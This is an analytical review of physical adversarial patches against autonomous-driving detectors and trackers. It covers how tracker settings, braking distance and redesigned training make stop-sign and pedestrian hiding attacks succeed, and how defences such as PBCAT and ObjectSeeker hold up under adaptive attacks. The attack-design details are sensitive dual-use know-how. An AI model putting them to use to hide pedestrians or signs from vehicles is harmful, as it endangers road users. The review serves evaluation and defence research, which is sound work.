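Suppose a camera records 30 frames a second, a patch makes the detector miss a pedestrian in 80% of them, and the system accepts a pedestrian as real after three detections in a row. How likely is such a run within two seconds, or 60 frames?

If the frames are independent, let a(n) be the chance that n frames contain no run of three detections. Then

a(n) = a(n − 1) − 0.8 × 0.2³ × a(n − 4)

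because a first run that ends at frame n needs three detections, a miss just before them and no earlier run. Starting from a(0) = a(1) = a(2) = 1 and a(3) = 0.992, this gives a(60) = 0.683. The system therefore accepts the pedestrian with a probability of about 32%.

In real video, consecutive frames are nearly identical, so misses tend to cluster. If another miss follows a miss 95% of the time, and another detection follows a detection 80% of the time, runs of misses average 20 frames and runs of detections average five, but the overall miss rate is still 80%.

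| Pattern of misses | Three detections in a row within 2 seconds | No detection at all for 2 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Independent frames | 32% | 0.00015% |
| Clustered, as above | 86% | 3.9% |
| Each 2-second stretch entirely missed or entirely detected | 20% | 80% |

Every row is compatible with an 80% success rate. Moderate clustering makes the system much more likely to accept the pedestrian, but it also makes a long gap thousands of times more likely.

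### How a tracker bridges a gap

Driving software usually passes detections to a tracker, which links each object's boxes across successive frames. Trackers commonly use a Kalman filter, which estimates each object's position and velocity and predicts where its box will be in the next frame. When a detection overlaps the prediction, the filter corrects its estimate. If there is no detection, the tracker can keep using the prediction.

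Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*, describe a tracker that creates a track after H consecutive detections and deletes it after R consecutive misses. For 30 frames a second, they use H = 6 and R = 60, following earlier research. With these settings, an attacker who only hides an object that the system already tracks must keep it hidden for two seconds before the tracker deletes its track.

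The first setting can help the attacker. If the system in the example above needed six detections in a row instead of three, the chance of accepting the pedestrian would fall from 32% to about 0.3%, assuming independent frames. A tracker can keep following an object it has already found when the detector misses it in some frames, but it can also take longer to accept an object that the detector finds only occasionally.

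Jia and colleagues conclude that a hiding attack needs a success rate above 98%, since 59 misses out of 60 frames are not enough to delete a track. That figure is only a rough guide, because the misses must be consecutive. If frames are independent, a patch with a 98.3% success rate causes 60 misses in a row only 36% of the time. A patch that fails for two seconds and then works perfectly for two has a success rate of only 50%, but it deletes the track.

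The requirement also depends on R, which is 6 in Apollo and 5 in Autoware, both open driving systems, according to the system-level study described next. With R = 6, an 80% miss rate has a 26% chance of deleting an existing track in any given six frames, even if misses are independent from frame to frame.

### Stop signs and pedestrians in a simulated car

In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (ICCV 2023), Wang, Luo and colleagues tested whether published attacks make a car break the law or hit someone. They used Eykholt and colleagues' stop-sign attack and two later ones, SIB from *Seeing isn't Believing* (2019) and FTE from *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* (2022).

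The researchers printed full-size signs, placed them beside a road and filmed them at distances from 45 metres down to 4. They measured how often each detector missed the sign in each of nine distance bands, then dropped detections at the same rates in a driving simulator. The simulated car had a Kalman-filter tracker, a planner from Apollo and standard speed and steering controllers. It made ten runs each at 25, 30 and 35 mph.

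The attacks' average success rates ranged from 5.2% on Faster R-CNN to 71.2% on YOLOv2, but the car never ran a stop sign. The tracker always registered the sign before the car reached its minimum braking distance. At 30 mph, for example, the car needed about 15 metres to stop, and YOLOv3 still detected the SIB sign in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 metres.

The 71.2% is also misleading because, in the same study, YOLOv2 missed an ordinary stop sign nearly as often.

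| Distance | Ordinary sign missed | Altered sign missed |
|---|---|---|
| 4–5 m | 0% | 41.8% |
| 5–10 m | 0% | 10.0% |
| 10–15 m | 28.7% | 23.8% |
| 15–20 m | 68.7% | 65.4% |
| 20–25 m | 100% | 99.9% |
| 25–45 m (four bands) | 100% | 100% |
| Average of the nine bands | 66.4% | 71.2% |

The attack adds less than five points to the average and has a clear effect only within 10 metres, where a car travelling at 25 mph is already too close to stop.

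Wang, Luo and colleagues then changed the training in two ways. Earlier attacks trained on all sign sizes equally often, but a car approaching a sign at constant speed records more frames in which the sign is small. The sign's width in pixels is inversely proportional to its distance, so the number of frames with a width near s is proportional to 1/s², and widths near 50 pixels are four times as common as widths near 100. The new training follows this distribution. It also leaves out distances too short for the car to stop and distances at which the detector rarely finds even an ordinary sign.

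| Attack | Speed | Signs run, original | Signs run, redesigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues' method, YOLOv2 | 25 mph | 0% | 100% |
| FTE, YOLOv3 | 25 mph | 0% | 40% |
| FTE, YOLOv3 | 30 mph | 0% | 100% |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 25 mph | 0% | 10% |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 30 mph | 0% | 80% |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 35 mph | 0% | 100% |

Together, the two changes raised the average from zero to about 72%. Changing only the size distribution gave about 20%, and changing only the distance range gave about 28%. The 10% for YOLOv5 at 25 mph also needed a smoothness penalty, because the patch hardly worked between 10 and 15 metres.

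Xu and colleagues' original T-shirt attack, applied digitally to filmed pedestrians, led to collisions in 47% of simulated runs on average, and the redesigned version led to collisions in 82%. The finding that earlier attacks had no effect on the car therefore applies to stop signs. However, the study gives no collision rate for a pedestrian without a patch, so it's unclear how much of the 47% the pattern caused.

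The zero results for stop signs also depend on how hard the car is assumed to brake. When Wang, Luo and colleagues assumed gentle braking of 3.4 m/s² instead of 6 m/s², the original FTE attack on YOLOv5 made the car run the sign in 20% of trials with Apollo's tracker settings and 50% with Autoware's.

The simulator also assumed that misses within a distance band were independent, but real misses probably cluster. As the table of miss patterns shows, clustering could make it easier for the tracker either to find the sign or to lose it.

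### A filmed approach to a pedestrian

Cao and colleagues tried to make the frame-level measure more relevant to safety by measuring the share of images in which at least one person has no box touching them. They call this the practical attack success rate. Their attack, P3A, uses the overlap loss described earlier.

The measure still describes single images, and it rises with the number of people in them. If a patch has an independent 20% chance of hiding each person, it hides at least one person in 67% of images that show five. Random patches already scored between 16% and 23% on the eight main detectors. The P3A patch trained on YOLOv2 scored only 31.2% on YOLOv4, where a random patch scored 18.2%.

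Cao and colleagues measured more directly how long a detector misses a person in a driving test. They filmed from a car moving at about 7 km/h towards a person who stood still, facing the camera, with an A4 print on the chest. They recorded the longest unbroken period in which YOLOv4-tiny drew no box on the person.

| Patch | Longest gap in frames | Longest gap in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| P3A | 69 | 2.30 |
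| Thys and colleagues' patch | 12 | 0.40 |
| T-SEA | 9 | 0.30 |
| NAP, designed to look natural | 5 | 0.17 |

When the person held a blank sheet instead, the detector found them reliably, with a confidence above 0.9.

The P3A gap began when the car was about 4 metres from the person and lasted until the car reached them. With R = 60, a tracker would keep the pedestrian's track for all but the last nine frames. With R = 6, it would delete the track after a fifth of a second, and the older patches' gaps of 9 and 12 frames would also be long enough for it to do so.

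Whether the gap matters depends on the car's speed. At 50 km/h, a car covers 4 metres in about 0.3 seconds and needs about 16 metres to stop with hard braking, so it would have to detect the pedestrian long before the gap began. At 7 km/h, it can stop in well under a metre once the brakes act, so losing the pedestrian at 4 metres could matter, for instance in a car park. The study reports one gap per patch, with no repeated drives, and did not test an automatic braking system.

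### Traffic signs and commercial cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four car models from 2023 and 2024 sold in the United States. Their paper, *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, was presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025. They reproduced the same three attacks, trained each on YOLOv5 and on Faster R-CNN, and stuck the printed patches onto stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs. They had no access to the cars' software. An attack counted as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

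Of the 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and training model, 28 failed in all three runs. The other two succeeded in all three, and both hid the stop sign from the same car. The overall success rate was 6.67%, while the original papers reported an average of 51.6% against detectors the attacks weren't trained on.

Three runs per combination are few, since an attack that works 63% of the time would still fail all three about one time in 20. The 28 failures together are much stronger evidence than any one of them.

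The researchers also found that three of the four car models store a sign's location until they have passed it. They placed a sign in front of a parked car for one or three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. The three models still responded to the sign, which an ordinary tracker would have dropped within seconds.

A hiding attack on such a car has to work throughout the approach. Wang, Xie and colleagues estimate its chance of success by dividing the approach into m stretches, each just long enough for the car to memorize a sign, and multiplying the miss rates:

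chance of hiding the sign = f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ, with m = d / (v × t)

Here d is the distance over which the car can detect the sign, v is the car's speed and t is the time the car needs to memorize a sign. If the miss rate is 0% in one stretch and 100% in another, the average is 50% but the product is zero. On the detectors the attacks were trained on, this calculation lowered the rate for Eykholt and colleagues' method from 56.8% to 6.6%, for SIB from 87.1% to 45.1% and for FTE from 47.5% to 5.2%.

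The formula treats the stretches as independent, and its result depends heavily on speed. With a miss rate of 80% everywhere, a detection distance of 30 metres and a memorizing time of one second, the chance of hiding the sign is about 65% at 35 mph but only 5% at 5 mph. The researchers drove at 5 mph for safety, which gave the cars far more time to find each sign than they would have on a road.

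Memory can't be the main reason for all the failed attacks. The car that missed the stop sign in both successful attacks remembers stop signs, and the only model that showed no such memory resisted all six stop-sign attacks. Poor transfer to unknown detectors is at least as likely an explanation. The result is also weak evidence about pedestrians, because a car can't safely assume that a person is still where it saw them a minute ago.

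A system that remembers the signs it detects is easier to fool with a false sign, because the attack only has to work for one stretch of frames. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports a 97% success rate for false signs on commercial cars.

### Attacks designed for the whole system

An attacker can also exploit the tracker instead of outlasting it. Jia and colleagues' "tracker hijacking" removes the real box and creates a similar one slightly to the side, close enough for the tracker to match it to the existing track. The tracker then predicts that the object will keep moving sideways. When the attack stops, the real box no longer matches the old track, so the object goes untracked until it has been detected six more times.

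The study tested this attack on 20 driving clips with YOLOv3. Attacking three consecutive frames broke the match almost every time, compared with at most 25% for only hiding the object. The patches were digital, and the study didn't simulate the car's response. A car at 50 km/h travels only 2.8 metres in six frames (0.2 seconds), although the false track can persist for two seconds. *ControlLoc* (2024) later hijacked tracks with printed patches and reports an average success rate of 77.5% in physical tests, including some with real vehicles.

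Two recent papers give further reasons not to rely on the tracker. In *Adversarial Tracking*, Wu, Chan and colleagues (2026) attacked only the detector and still cut the tracking accuracy of four Kalman-filter trackers, from about 55 to 16 on a 100-point scale with YOLOv3. Their attack changes the whole image and mainly adds false boxes, so it doesn't show that a vanishing patch would do the same. Some newer trackers pass learned features from frame to frame instead of linking finished boxes. In one example from *Out of Sight, Out of Track* (2026), a single frame with optimized blur made such a tracker lose people's identities, and it had not recovered them 15 frames later.

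It remains difficult to keep a detector fooled from frame to frame with a patch on clothing. In *Dynamic Deception*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) tested whether patterned T-shirts could make a simulated car detect a stop sign that wasn't there. One pedestrian never stopped the car in ten runs. Two pedestrians who each wore half of the pattern and walked alongside the car stopped it in up to 50% of runs, but they had no effect when standing still.

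Some driving systems have no separate detector or tracker and plan directly from camera images. *Off the Rails* (2026) found that, for one such planner, a single patch raised the share of cases with an unsafe time to collision from 4.9% to 22.8%. The patch was trained to disrupt the planned path rather than hide an object, but the result shows that a physical attack doesn't always have to defeat a tracker.

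Frame-level tests clearly overstate the danger of the older stop-sign attacks, which worked mostly where the car didn't need to see the sign. The redesigned attacks recovered much of the effect, but in simulation and against detectors whose weights the attacker had. Wang, Xie and colleagues left these attacks out of the commercial tests because nobody had shown that they transfer to other detectors. The low success rate on real cars therefore applies only to attacks that ignore braking distance.

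## Defences that restore hidden detections

A tracker can't restore an object that the detector never reports. A vanishing attack also gives other defences little information, because it removes the object's box and makes the output the same as for an empty street. If a patch instead makes the detector label a person as a dog, a second program can crop the box and check the label.

A patch that hides an object is still in the image, and the detector often still computes low-scoring boxes for the object but doesn't report them. Defences look for the patch, train the detector to withstand it, or alter the image and check whether a missing box reappears.

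### Finding the patch and blacking it out

*Segment and Complete* (Liu, Levine and colleagues, 2021) puts a second network in front of the detector to mark the pixels that seem to belong to a patch. The defence paints those pixels black and passes the image to the unmodified detector.

The network often marks only part of the patch, so a further step fills in the shape. If the patch is a square of known size, the defence blacks out every square of that size that differs from the marked area by no more than a set fraction γ of the patch's area. Suppose the patch has 10,000 pixels and γ is 0.3. If the network marks 7,500 of those pixels and 300 pixels outside the patch, it misclassifies 2,800 pixels, equal to 28% of the patch's area. This is within the 30% limit, so the completed mask is guaranteed to cover the whole patch.

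The guarantee does not cover the network's accuracy under attack. In practice, the defence starts with γ at 0.1 and raises it only until some square fits, so a false square elsewhere could end the search too early.

The table gives mAP for Faster R-CNN on COCO photographs, each with a 100 × 100 pixel patch at a random position. An adaptive attack optimizes the patch against the defence as well as the detector.

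| Defence | No patch | Attack on the detector only | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0 | 14.4 | 14.4 |
| JPEG compression | 45.6 | 37.2 | 18.0 |
| Adversarial training | 40.2 | 18.6 | 18.6 |
| Segment and Complete | 49.0 | 45.0 | 44.0 |

Most of the resistance to adaptive attacks came from training the second network on patches designed to fool it. With neither that training nor the shape completion, mAP under adaptive attack was 18.7.

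The attack raises the detector's total training loss, so some of the damage is false detections. The study's test with printed patches measured only false detections, and therefore provides no evidence about restoring detections of hidden objects in front of a camera.

Even removing a patch perfectly may not restore the detection, because it leaves a plain black patch on the object, and covering alone can badly impair Faster R-CNN, as Wu and colleagues showed with grey patches. Zheng and colleagues likewise found that several defences located larger patches more accurately but restored fewer detections of the people behind them.

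### Training the detector on patched images

In *PBCAT* (2025), Li, Zhu and colleagues changed the detector instead of the image. They trained Faster R-CNN, FCOS and DN-DETR, a detection transformer, on images altered to attack them. Each training step works roughly as follows:

1. Give each labelled object a 50% chance of receiving a square patch, placed at random around the middle of its box.
2. Divide the patch into 64 smaller squares and keep the 32 in which the pixels affect the loss most.
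3. Add noise to the whole image, changing no pixel by more than 4/255 of the full range.
4. Compute the gradient once, then use it to change the pixels so that the loss rises and the detector's weights so that it falls.

The random placement matters because a detector could otherwise learn to infer an object's box from the position of its patch.

The table gives AP for people on Faster R-CNN under adaptive attacks. The patch results use INRIA photographs, and the clothing results use rendered people.

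| Defence | No patch | Thys and colleagues' patch | Hu and colleagues' clothing | Camouflage clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2 | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Segment and Complete | 96.2 | 57.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Training with faint noise only | 95.9 | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| PBCAT | 95.4 | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

PBCAT costs less than one point of AP on clean photographs. It is also the only defence in the table that keeps more than half of the AP against clothing covered in an adversarial pattern. (For Hu and colleagues' clothing, the paper gives 60.2 in its main results and 63.3 in two later tables.)

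Despite the method's name, training with patches alone did not help against Thys and colleagues' patch. It left AP at 35.4, slightly worse than no defence. Adding the faint noise raised AP to 72.8, and choosing the squares by gradient raised it to 77.6. The benefit varies between detectors. Against the same patch, AP rose from 2.4 to 56.3 on DN-DETR but only from 53.9 to 58.0 on FCOS.

Training Faster R-CNN took 44 hours on eight consumer graphics cards, compared with 34 hours for training with faint noise only. The trained detector keeps the same architecture, so it should need no extra time per image.

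Li, Zhu and colleagues did not test YOLO because the method needs a backbone already adversarially trained on ImageNet, and none was available for YOLO's custom networks. They expect the method to help YOLO too. Their physical evidence is four videos of people in adversarial clothing. The trained Faster R-CNN detected the wearer in most frames, but they give no detection rate.

### Detecting on masked copies of the image

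*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) doesn't need to find the patch. It draws evenly spaced vertical and horizontal lines across the image. For each line, it blacks out everything on one side and runs an ordinary detector on the rest, then does the same for the other side. Thirty lines in each direction give 120 masked copies, plus the original image. Any line that doesn't cross the patch produces one copy in which the patch is completely blacked out.

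The defence then discards a box from a masked copy if a box from the original image covers enough of it, for instance 60%. It groups the remaining boxes and merges each group into one. When a patch hides a person, the original image has no box around that person, so the defence keeps the boxes from the masked copies.

The guarantee applies to one labelled object in one image. Whatever pattern the attacker puts on the patch, the output will include a box with the correct label that covers more than a fraction T of the object's true box. This holds for a single patch of a stated size and shape, at every position in a stated set, even if the attacker knows the defence. Xiang and colleagues consider positions over the object, close to it and far from it. Their examples include square patches covering 2% of the image, placed anywhere over the object, and rectangular patches covering 1%, placed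 anywhere far from it. In a 416 × 416 image, the 2% patch is about 59 pixels wide.

To certify an object, the procedure goes through every allowed patch position. For each one, it needs a masked copy without the patch in which the detector finds a box that satisfies

(τ × area of the found box − area of the found box outside the object) / area of the object > T

where τ is the coverage at which the defence discards a box. The factor τ allows for a trick. The attacker controls what the detector reports on the original image and could create a false box there so that the defence discards the good one. But the false box would have to cover a fraction τ of the good box, so it would also cover part of the object.

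Suppose a person's box is 100 pixels wide and 250 tall, with a 60-pixel patch at its centre. A horizontal line just above the patch leaves the person's top 95 pixels visible, and one just below it leaves the bottom 95. If the detector draws a box around either visible part, it covers 38% of the person. With τ = 0.6, the guaranteed overlap is about 23%. If the patch is in a far corner of the image, a line can separate it from the whole person, and the guaranteed overlap rises to 60%. Patches on the object are therefore harder to certify against.

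The guarantee sets no upper limit on the size of the box. A "person" box around the whole image would satisfy it, even though it wouldn't show where the person was. Certification also requires the object's true box, so researchers can count the objects in a labelled dataset that have the guarantee, but a camera system can't check whether a particular pedestrian has it.

The earlier defence by Xiang and Mittal could certify about 30% of the objects in Pascal VOC and 10% of those in COCO against a patch covering 1% of the image and far from the object. ObjectSeeker certified two to six times as many, an increase of roughly 10 to 40 percentage points, and lowered performance on clean images by about 1%. Many objects therefore still have no guarantee. The guarantee also doesn't cover a pattern that fills the scene, because no half of the image is free of it. Onoda and colleagues' full-scene attack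 lowered recall despite ObjectSeeker.

The defence is slow because it runs the detector many times. *Fight Fire with Fire* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports about 4 seconds per image with Faster R-CNN and 1.4 seconds with YOLOv8 on a high-end consumer graphics card.

### Adding defensive patches

Feng and colleagues' own defence looks for suppressed "candidate boxes" that score too low for the detector to report but above a much lower threshold, 0.05 for YOLO and 0.075 for Faster R-CNN. It then pastes a small trained image on or near each one and runs the detector again.

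One study describes a defence that uses two kinds of image. A "canary" shows an object such as a zebra, optimized so that the detector finds it in a normal scene but misses it near an adversarial patch. If the detector misses the zebra, the system raises an alarm. A "woodpecker" has a pattern trained to counteract the patch, and the system raises an alarm if a new person appears in the output. In the study's example, plain black, grey or noisy squares in the same place did not make the detector find the person again.

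The test included 6,800 digital images with patches, 1,960 photographs of printed patches and 6,071 clean images. With both kinds of defensive patch, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.964 out of 1. On Faster R-CNN, the scores were 0.83 to 0.87 for digital patches and above 0.99 for printed ones.

The combined method raised a false alarm on 5.5% of clean images and took about 0.1 seconds per image. At ten images a second, it would raise a false alarm about every two seconds on average. Real attacks are presumably rare, so nearly all alarms would be false unless the system also required several alarms in a row. When the detector finds the canary and no new object appears, the system keeps the original detections, so the pasted images don't reduce accuracy.

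An attacker who knows the defence could try to push the candidate boxes' scores below 0.05 as well, so that the defence has nowhere to put a canary. Feng and colleagues tested this on YOLOv8, enlarging the patch by 10% whenever the optimization failed. In their illustrated example, the attack on a child covering 33,617 pixels succeeded only when the patch reached 27,198 pixels, or 81% of the child's area.

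A smaller patch would hide the child from an ordinary detector. YOLOv8 normally reports a box only if its score is at least 0.25, so a patch that lowers the score to 0.2 is enough to hide a person. The larger patch had to lower it to 0.05, a fifth of that threshold. Over 40 images, the average patch grew from 11,275 pixels (22% of the object's area) when it only had to hide the object to 53,913 pixels (105%) when it also had to hide the candidate boxes. One optimization method produced these sizes, and a better one might need less area.

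Another adaptive attack leaves the candidate boxes in place and trains the patch to keep the canary visible. This worked in 338 of 488 images against a single canary in a fixed position, and in 228 against a single woodpecker. No attack succeeded when the defence chose at random between two positions and, for canaries, also among three animals. However, a patch apparently counted as a success only if it beat every combination. A patch that beat half of them would fail this test but still escape detection half the time on a single image, though probably not over many frames.

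### Comparing defences on the same attacks

These studies use different attacks and measures, so their results can't be ranked directly. Zheng and colleagues therefore tested 11 defences on a common set of 94,000 images, made by applying each of their 94 patches to 1,000 images from INRIA and COCO. Most of the patches are meant to hide people, and the team placed those on every labelled person.

The table gives AP for people, averaged over 11 detectors, for the nine defences without a guarantee. "Lowest AP" is the worst result for any detector and hiding attack.

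| Defence | AP with patches | Lowest AP | AP without patches | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.74 | | 92.70 | |
| NutNet | 76.53 | 55.79 | 89.41 | 0.07 s |
| PAD | 76.12 | 40.99 | 91.41 | About 30 s |
| NAPGuard | 75.94 | 46.93 | 92.68 | 0.46 s |
| LGS | 71.58 | 29.55 | 86.64 | 0.83 s |
| Adversarial YOLO | 63.12 | 26.59 | 92.69 | 0.06 s |
| Segment and Complete | 60.88 | 20.62 | 92.70 | 0.04 s |
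| Jedi | 58.85 | 18.96 | 87.86 | 3.4 s |
| Zmask | 56.71 | 6.43 | 90.99 | 0.42 s |
| DIFFender | 56.23 | 11.98 | 86.55 | 12 s |

The top three defences are within one point of each other on average, but NutNet has the best worst-case result and is much faster than the other two. It reconstructs the image with a network trained only on clean images and masks the areas that the network reconstructs poorly. NAPGuard, which uses a separate detector to find patches, has almost no effect on clean images. On Faster R-CNN, NAPGuard came first with an AP of 85.81, compared with 46.37 without a defence.

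NAPGuard located patches most accurately, but NutNet left the lowest attack success rate despite being only average at locating them.

Segment and Complete did much worse on the benchmark than in its own paper, probably because its original tests used patches similar to those in its training data, while the benchmark includes many other kinds. Retraining on the new dataset supports this explanation. It raised Segment and Complete's AP against the patch design from Wu and colleagues' invisibility cloak from 4.17 to 71.29, even though the training data did not include that design. Retraining raised the AP of three defences by 15 points on average.

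Most defences helped little against two attacks that disguise the patch as a picture of a dog. Zheng and colleagues conclude that these patches are hard to recognize because they differ statistically from other adversarial patches, not because they contain less fine detail. The dog patches also did less damage, so there was less to restore. Without a defence, AP stayed above 70, compared with 34 to 44 under three other attacks.

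Zheng and colleagues tested ObjectSeeker on a smaller scale, with a limited number of patches. With one patch, ObjectSeeker raised AP on Faster R-CNN from 43.67 to 71.45, while NutNet reached 86.12. A defence with a guarantee, such as ObjectSeeker, can therefore do worse on average than one without, at least against attackers who don't take either defence into account.

The researchers also took 540 pictures of printed patches from 3, 6 and 9 metres away. Defences that had done well in digital tests generally did well on these pictures too, but PAD fell behind because it often mistook people for patches and masked them.

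### When the attack adapts to the defence

Zheng and colleagues then trained patches against the defences. Segment and Complete was easy to bypass, while PAD remained largely effective. This may partly be because the attack on PAD was weak. PAD relies on a large segmentation model, and the researchers could not trace gradients through it, so they only made the patch blend in with its surroundings. An attack that targeted the segmentation model more directly might work better.

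Jedi and Zmask ranked low in the main test but resisted adaptive attacks better than some higher-ranked defences. Jedi detects areas with unusually dense information, and Zmask detects unusually strong responses inside the network. According to Zheng and colleagues, a patch that avoids these traits loses much of its ability to hide people from the detector.

*PBCAT* reports results for adaptive attacks on Faster R-CNN. Against Thys and colleagues' patch, AP was 64.4 with Jedi, 47.0 with NAPGuard, 24.1 with LGS and 37.3 without a defence. NAPGuard and LGS had both kept AP above 80 on Faster R-CNN in the benchmark's main test. The two studies use different images and patches, but a fall this large suggests that the main ranking mostly reflects how defences perform against attackers who don't know about them.

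Results for Segment and Complete differ even among adaptive tests. Its own paper reported a drop of only one point, *PBCAT* measured an AP of 57.1 against a patch and 0.3 against clothing, and it was easy to bypass in the benchmark. Adaptive attacks need careful design, and a defence's creators may not find the strongest one.

### Tests on off-object patches and Faster R-CNN

Most of this evidence concerns patches on the object.

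| Defence or study | Off-object patches | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| Segment and Complete | Random positions, with no separate result | Yes |
| PBCAT | No | Yes |
| ObjectSeeker | Yes, close to the object and far from it | Only in later studies |
| Defensive patches | No | Yes |
| Zheng and colleagues' benchmark | No hiding attacks | Yes |

Segment and Complete kept mAP above 40 on COCO against patches trained with the DPatch method. The patches were placed at random positions, so many were probably away from most objects, but the study doesn't report results for those cases separately. ObjectSeeker's original tests used Mask R-CNN and the one-stage detector YOLOR.

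Removing an off-object patch should work better than removing one on the object, because blacking out a poster on a wall hides no part of a pedestrian. None of these studies compares the two cases. Saha and colleagues' context-limiting training targets off-object patches, but they tested it only on YOLOv2.
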